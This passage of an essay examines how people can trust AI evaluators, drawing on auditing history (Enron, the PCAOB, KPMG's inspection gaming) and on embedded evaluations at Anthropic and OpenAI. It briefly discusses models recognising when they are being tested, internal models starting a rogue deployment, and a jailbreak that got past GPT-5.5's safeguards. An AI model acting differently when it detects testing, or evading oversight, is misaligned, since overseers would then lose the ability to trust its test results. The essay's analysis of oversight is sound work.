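A relying party, such as the hospital's managers, differs from either friend because it has no verdict of its own to stand by. The managers can't act on Kelly's view because they can't tell which evaluator weighed the evidence correctly. They also shouldn't simply average the evaluators' opinions. If Arden and Boyle each pass the system and each put the chance of a flaw at 7.3%, the average is 7.3%, but two independent passes justify an estimate of 2.4%. Kenny Easwaran and colleagues (2016) call this effect *synergy*.

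Evaluators can mislead their readers by changing their verdicts to agree with each other. Suppose Boyle is about to fail the system but defers to Arden after they discuss it, and passes it instead. The managers see two passes and put the chance of a flaw at 2.4%. Had they seen Boyle's original verdict, they would have been justified in putting it at just over 52%. Evaluators should therefore write down their verdicts before they confer, and publish any original verdict they later change.

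METR published two versions of each of its spring reviews. One assessed Anthropic's report as METR had received it, and the other took account of changes that Anthropic had made or planned to make. In the original May review, METR (2026) raised a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented its survey, but in the updated one it had no issues with the presentation. A reader who saw both could tell exactly which criticism Anthropic's revision had answered, though she might also think METR was contradicting itself.

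Lackey uses disagreement to criticise the view that experts are authorities. Linda Zagzebski thinks that an authority's word should replace a layperson's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. Following Joseph Raz, she argues that anyone who sometimes overrules a better judge will be wrong more often. For example, if a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, someone who always guesses green will be right 75% of the time, but someone who guesses green only 75% of the time will be right 62.5% of the time.

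Lackey objects that this makes it vital to choose the right authority, which is hardest when the experts disagree. She also thinks it would oblige people to believe an authority's most outrageous statements. She prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else. This fits the hospital better, because if Arden were an authority, the managers would have to ignore both Boyle's fail and any serious errors that their own doctors found in a trial. Raz's argument depends on the layperson having no other relevant information, but the managers also have Boyle's report.

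### Should laypeople stop choosing between experts?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that philosophers should stop looking for rules that would let novices choose between experts. He accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence distinguish good experts from bad ones, but he thinks only experts can use that evidence properly when a dispute is serious.

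Independence, for example, is hard for an outsider to judge. Scientists often depend on one another, and usually they should. A biologist accepts findings from chemistry that she could not reproduce, and ignores lines of research that her colleagues have abandoned. An outsider may suspect groupthink, but Levy argues that they would need detailed knowledge of the field to know whether the dependence is excessive. Track records are also hard to judge. If your new brake pads work, you know your mechanic can fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

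Philosophers use the term *epistemic trespassing* for an expert in one field passing judgement on questions in another, and they generally regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who rules on a dispute between experts is doing much the same thing with even less knowledge. In practice, he thinks, people extend the trust they already have, for example from a newspaper to the scientist it quotes. Checking credentials will not help people who start with bad sources, because they will check the credentials against other bad sources. He would rather people improved the institutions that signal whom to trust.

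His argument is strongest against rulings on difficult technical questions. METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much weight to give an alignment test when the model may have recognised that it was being tested. A civil servant who decided that question on her own would be overstepping her expertise, and checking both sides' credentials would hardly help her.

Levy's argument is weaker against the simpler checks. Readers don't need to understand hacking to see that two reports describe different versions of Mythos Preview. Levy is mainly concerned with long disputes such as the one over climate change, and he suggests that if easy checks could settle these disputes, people would already have used them. People are less likely to have already used them on a report about an AI model that came out last week.

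The civil servant can also report the disagreement without resolving it, by telling the minister what each evaluator thinks and which decisions depend on who is right. She still has to decide which evaluators are worth mentioning, so she cannot avoid Levy's problem entirely, but this takes less expertise than deciding who is right.

### Acting without a verdict

After one pass and one independent fail, the chance that the drug-order system is flawed is just over 52%, so it seems right to suspend judgement, believing neither that the system is sound nor that it is flawed. But the managers must still decide whether to use it on Monday. The hospital whose pharmacist checks every order could accept at most a 9.1% chance of a flaw, so it should not start using the system.

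Suspending judgement doesn't always favour caution in this way, and the managers would still have to decide what to do. If the hospital were already using the system when Boyle's report arrived, continuing to use it would mean relying on Arden being right. The managers would have to weigh the risk of a flaw against the harm of switching the system off, which might be considerable if the staff no longer had another way to prepare orders.

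The hospital might want a third evaluator to break the tie. If that evaluator worked independently and passed the system, the chance of a flaw would fall to about 26%, still higher than before anyone tested it. Three passes against one fail would leave the chance at 9.9%, still slightly too high. The hospital would need four passes against one fail, which would lower it to 3.4%. Going by the majority would therefore be a serious mistake when evaluators have these pass rates.

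Asking Boyle what it found would be cheaper. If Boyle says that the system confuses two drugs with similar names, the pharmacist can enter some orders for those drugs and check for the error. If it appears, Arden's pass hardly matters. If it does not appear in many realistic attempts, the managers have good reason to doubt Boyle's fail and can ask Boyle to explain it.

Sometimes a disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Experts have not settled how much better Mythos Preview is at finding software flaws, but the person who runs the hospital's computers does not need to wait for them. Epoch AI concluded that wide access to such models would force people to fix flaws much faster, and AISI recommended regular security updates, tighter access controls and better logs. Those precautions make sense whether the surge in known flaws came from a better model or a bigger budget.

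METR's disagreement with Anthropic mattered for some decisions and not for others. Both thought the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, so in the spring of 2026 the minister had no reason to take emergency measures over that model. But METR's objections would have mattered much more than its agreement if the minister had been deciding whether to let companies rely on staff surveys to show that their next models were safe.

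## Do accreditation, law and penalties give better reasons to believe?

Arden passed the hospital's drug-order system and Boyle failed it, and the managers can't judge either evaluator's tests. Suppose they learn that a public body reopens a sample of Arden's old evaluations every year, and that Arden would lose its licence if an inspector found it had passed a system without testing it properly. The managers can understand this arrangement without technical training. It gives them some reason to believe Arden's pass, because a careless or lying evaluator would have risked its licence by issuing it. That reason doesn't depend on Arden's word, so a reductionist can accept it.

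### When a threat counts as evidence

Suppose Arden would keep a client worth $200,000 by hiding a flaw, and would have to pay $1 million if anyone found out. Even a wholly selfish Arden would report the flaw if it thought the chance of discovery was above 20%. If it thought the chance was 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to make it report the flaw.

The threat's value to the managers depends on how much it changes Arden's work. Suppose, as before, that Arden's tests miss 20% of flawed systems and that it conceals one in eight of the flaws it finds. A threat that ended the concealment would lower the chance that a system that passed is flawed from 7.3% to 5.0%. If fear of inspection also made Arden test hard enough to halve its misses, the chance would fall to 2.6%. No threat would help Arden find flaws that nobody yet knows how to detect.

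If hospital software orders a wrong dose, somebody will probably trace the error. But an evaluator that understates a small risk of catastrophe will usually appear to have been right, because the catastrophe probably won't happen. An inspector therefore has to ask whether the evaluator had enough evidence for its verdict at the time, regardless of what happened afterwards.

Discovering an evaluator's fault achieves little unless someone punishes it, and whoever does so must not gain from false reports or depend on the evaluator's clients. The penalty must also reach the people who decide what goes in a report, because they may profit from a false pass even if it ruins their employer.

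### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Financial auditing has long faced these problems. American companies that sell shares to the public must have an outside auditor attest to their accounts, and most investors could not repeat the audit, just as the managers could not repeat Arden's tests.

The risk of losing its reputation does not always stop an auditor from approving inaccurate accounts, though some judges used to think that risk was enough of a deterrent. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that an audit firm would not help a client hide fraud, because two years of fees could not approach what the firm would lose if people came to distrust it. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned about $52 million from it in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen still approved accounts that Enron later had to correct, and the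 corrections cut Enron's reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

Easterbrook was right about the firm's interests, but the partners in Houston had different ones, because Enron provided a very large part of their income and only a small part of Andersen's. More than half of the $52 million was for consulting and other non-audit work. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in early 2001.

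The outside checks were weak too. The big firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. In about 25 years of these reviews, no large firm had received a bad one, so investors could learn nothing from a pass. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, had caught Andersen approving false accounts at another client, Waste Management. In June 2001 it fined Andersen $7 million, about what the firm earned from Enron in seven weeks.

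The penalty that finished Andersen was for obstructing justice, not for bad auditing. Its staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm in June 2002. It stopped auditing public companies that August. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, the firm had already collapsed.

### What inspectors have found since

In July 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to replace audit firms' reviews of one another. The SEC appoints its members, and listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and they reopen the files of selected audits. The board can fine or ban a firm. The same law stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors,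 but a committee of independent directors must now do this.

In 2024, inspectors still found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 39% of the audits they examined, compared with 46% in 2023 and 40% in 2022. The American arms of the four largest firms did better, at 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. In 2013, the rates at those four firms ranged from a little under 30% to about half.

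An auditor can skip a necessary check on figures that happen to be right, and the inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so it doesn't follow that 39% of company accounts are false. Choosing riskier audits also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement since 2013 is real.

Better evidence comes from comparing audits that the board could inspect with audits that it could not. Some governments kept its inspectors out, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States according to whether their auditors were open to inspection. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client could fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections of their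 auditors began, which suggests that investors found the figures more believable. Neither study assigned inspections at random, but the Gujarat experiment, which did randomise its reforms, supports the same conclusion.

Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010), however, found that companies seemed to ignore the board's reports on audit firms when choosing an auditor. This may be partly because the law keeps criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within a year. An investor can therefore have good reason to trust audits somewhat more than before 2002 without being able to tell which firms deserve that trust.

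Inspectors can also find faults in a firm's work long before anyone stops the firm. In May 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a small audit firm with hundreds of listed clients, for what it called a "massive fraud" affecting more than 1,500 filings. The board's inspectors had already criticised the firm's audits, but it had kept signing new ones.

### Where the regress can stop

KPMG, another of the four largest firms, hired people from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors were going to examine, and had staff rework the files before the inspections. The SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. The reworked files were poor evidence about KPMG's other audits, just as a model's good conduct in tests is poor evidence about its conduct elsewhere if it can detect which conversations are tests.

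The PCAOB oversees KPMG, the SEC oversees the PCAOB, and Congress oversees the SEC. The sociologist Susan Shapiro observed in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) that each new guardian is one more party that people have to trust. Hardwig made a similar point about science in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), arguing that no institution is "people-proof". Safeguards can reduce the need to rely on a scientist's character but can't remove it.

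That is true, but a new guardian can still give the managers better reason to believe a report. If we ignore Boyle's report and again assume a 25% chance that Arden is captured, the chance of a flaw after its pass is 10%. The hospital whose pharmacist checks every order can accept only 9.1%. If an inspectorate strips four in five captured evaluators of their licences and Arden still has its own, the chance that Arden is captured drops to about 6%, and the chance of a flaw drops to 8.0%, which is within the hospital's limit.

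If the managers distrust the inspectorate as much as they distrust Arden, and think there is a 25% chance that it never removes anyone, the chance of a flaw is 8.6%. Even a perfect check on the inspectorate could only bring that back down to 8.0%, which wouldn't change what the hospital should do, so the managers can stop checking there. They would need to check further if one company had influence over both Arden and the inspectorate. In the worst case, the inspectorate would fail exactly when Arden did, so the licence would give no extra reason to trust Arden, and the chance of a flaw would be 10% again.

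The regress can also end with people who gain by exposing mistakes. James Chanos, an investor who profits when share prices fall, began betting against Enron in November 2000 after reading its published accounts. He didn't need an official's permission, and others could read the same accounts, so nobody needed to trust his motives. Few people are in his position in AI evaluation, because developers keep so much of the evidence private.

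### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The newest arrangements for AI deal mainly with evaluators' access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator working inside the company can watch a model during training and see how staff use it before its public release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do such work, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

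Anthropic's terms for the six METR staff it admitted in October 2026 are generous by the standards of the field. They can use internal tools roughly as the company's own risk assessors do, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

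The assessment that METR published three weeks later was done under broader terms that covered any non-public information, so its heavy redactions don't show how the narrower categories will work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were concerned about trade secrets.

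OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access in September. The programme OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, gives Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce a defined task each. METR, for example, is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within the access it has agreed to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad it exists and thinks the four organisations were well chosen.

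Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read their raw chains of thought and examine some of OpenAI's unpublished alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It pays Transluce no fee but covers the computing costs. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses only one request in twenty, the pilot will be close to what Transluce wanted. A favourable conclusion would deserve much less weight if OpenAI refused half the requests.

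However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models could start a rogue deployment before any outsider had used them, so the public will learn least about internal use, where Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but the Foundation oversees OpenAI, and outsiders have to trust the committee to put safety ahead of the company's interests.

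Apollo's team of six has four months for the pilot, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Under one of the pilot's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

This rule has an advantage, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong and a company that signs a statement has more to lose if it proves false. But an employee who privately contradicts the official account is valuable because the company has not approved what she says. METR sought that sort of independent check when it interviewed an Anthropic employee in 2025. Under Apollo's terms, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

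Anthropic has a further evaluator in Accenture, a consulting company. It will pay Accenture for the work, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports, while conceding that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also admits that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to sell services built on Claude. American law would not let a financial auditor go into business with a company whose accounts it audits. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm. It broke away before Enron collapsed, so the history is no evidence against it.)

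### An examiner's powers

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Gyges replies that nobody can opt out of legally required oversight, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic can make them leave. Critics cited in the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026) point to the auditing industry's record and ask for stronger government regulation.

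The critics are right that bank regulators have powers METR lacks. An American bank must admit its examiners, and obstructing them is a crime. Their agency can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its executives. Gyges exaggerates in saying that regulators send bankers to prison, since that takes a prosecutor and a court. Gyges also suggests that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable rights. A contract that guaranteed METR two years inside the company, whatever METR published, would remove much of the pressure to stay on good terms with the company.

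The comparison also fails in a way that favours METR, which can publish its reports as testimony to the public. Bank examiners usually don't tell the public what they find, and a bank isn't allowed to disclose its rating. Depositors trust a bank because examiners can force it to change and because the government insures their money, whereas METR can't force Anthropic to do anything.

A regulator's powers also do little good if it doesn't use them. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had left 31 supervisory warnings unresolved, about three times as many as similar banks had. The examiners had access and had noticed many of the problems, but their superiors were slow to make the bank fix them.

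### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has had powers more like an examiner's since August 2026. It can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and supplying misleading information is itself an offence.

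These powers apply to developers rather than evaluators, but they still help someone who relies on an evaluator. Much of what METR knows about a company comes from the company's answers to questions, and a developer that tells METR one thing and the Commission another now takes a risk. The size of that risk depends on whether the Commission has enough skilled staff to notice the discrepancy. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release, so a model may be in use for months before the Commission examines it.

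American rules are weaker. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to use any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. IT之家 reports that Anthropic expected its share sale to value it at over $2 trillion, about two million times the maximum penalty. A finding of dishonesty would presumably hurt the company far more than the fine.

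In April 2026, an Illinois bill proposed verifying whether companies comply with their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). At the federal level, Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge gives some evidence of what a company intends, but very little about what would happen if it changed its mind.

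A dispute over GPT-5.5 that April shows the limits of a government evaluator without legal powers. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for hacking. In six hours, its experts found a "universal jailbreak" that bypassed those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak. But the institute was unable to test the final version properly, and OpenAI released the model.

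Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe. He accepted that the new safeguards might work, but objected that a company had no obligation to listen to evaluators or wait for them. The institute is competent and has no commercial tie to OpenAI, so there is little reason for the usual doubts about an evaluator. But its finding no longer applied once OpenAI changed the safeguards. A reader reassured to hear that "the British government tested GPT-5.5" would have been relying on a test that a different version had failed.

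### What the proposals would fix

*Accreditation* is meant to answer doubts about an evaluator's competence. Brundage and colleagues want a programme with several levels of certification and separate endorsements for specialties. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends regular tests against an agreed list of skills, public registers, a complaints procedure and published disciplinary decisions. A hospital could then look Arden up in a register, much as a patient can look up a doctor.

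A register of evaluators is only as reliable as the test for joining it. Without technical standards for capability tests, an accreditor might check only paperwork. American medical laboratories must regularly analyse samples whose contents they don't know, and they can lose the right to run a test if they get too many wrong. An accreditor could instead test evaluators similarly, by sending them models with planted flaws. This would show whether they can find known kinds of flaw, but not whether they can judge the risk of a catastrophe. Accreditation also doesn't give evaluators access to AI systems or to information about them.

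Threats of discipline may also lack credibility while few organisations can do the work, a shortage the Frontier Model Forum notes. After Andersen's collapse, only four very large audit firms remained. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of seeking a conviction that might have destroyed it. If only three organisations could assess a frontier model, an accreditor would be reluctant to withdraw accreditation from one of them.

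*An auditor of auditors* would address doubts about evaluators' honesty and care. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its most useful power would be access to an evaluator's private files. It could have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment and told the public whether that evidence supported the conclusion. It would need a right to see the developers' secrets that evaluators hold, which Partnership on AI suggests writing into the rules of professional associations. It still would not see what a developer had withheld from the evaluator. It would also have to judge evaluators against standards that nobody has written yet, whereas the PCAOB began with a long tradition of accounting rules.

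*Liability* would make evaluators pay for harm that follows from careless reports, but courts have been wary of imposing it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on a balance sheet that included more than $700,000 of fictitious assets. The auditors had supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that their client would show them to lenders. New York's highest court still held that the lender could sue them for fraud but not for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Other courts have since allowed more claims, but people who read an AI evaluation online are the kind of indeterminate class that worried Cardozo.

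Liability to a smaller group seems more workable. If Arden knew that the hospital would rely on its report, the hospital could sue it for skipping a necessary test. Arden would then have a reason to be honest and careful, provided it had assets or insurance to lose. Partnership on AI would require professional insurance once insurers offer suitable policies. But liability might also lead Arden to protect itself by failing sound systems or writing reports too vague to be wrong. The threat of a lawsuit has almost no force when the harm would be catastrophic, whether against Arden or against an insurer. Liability also can't make up for missing access, and it may even discourage evaluators from testing models they can see only in part.

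*Legal protection for evaluators* has the opposite effect. A developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards, so a researcher who publishes a jailbreak could lose her account or face a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours" for good-faith research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established good practice, which is meant to keep the protection from excusing carelessness. A safe harbour would make bad news easier to publish, so a reader could infer a little more from its absence. It would not make evaluators more skilled. It would also not have helped the UK institute in April, which needed time with the final version of GPT-5.5. Only a duty on OpenAI to provide that time or delay the release would have helped.
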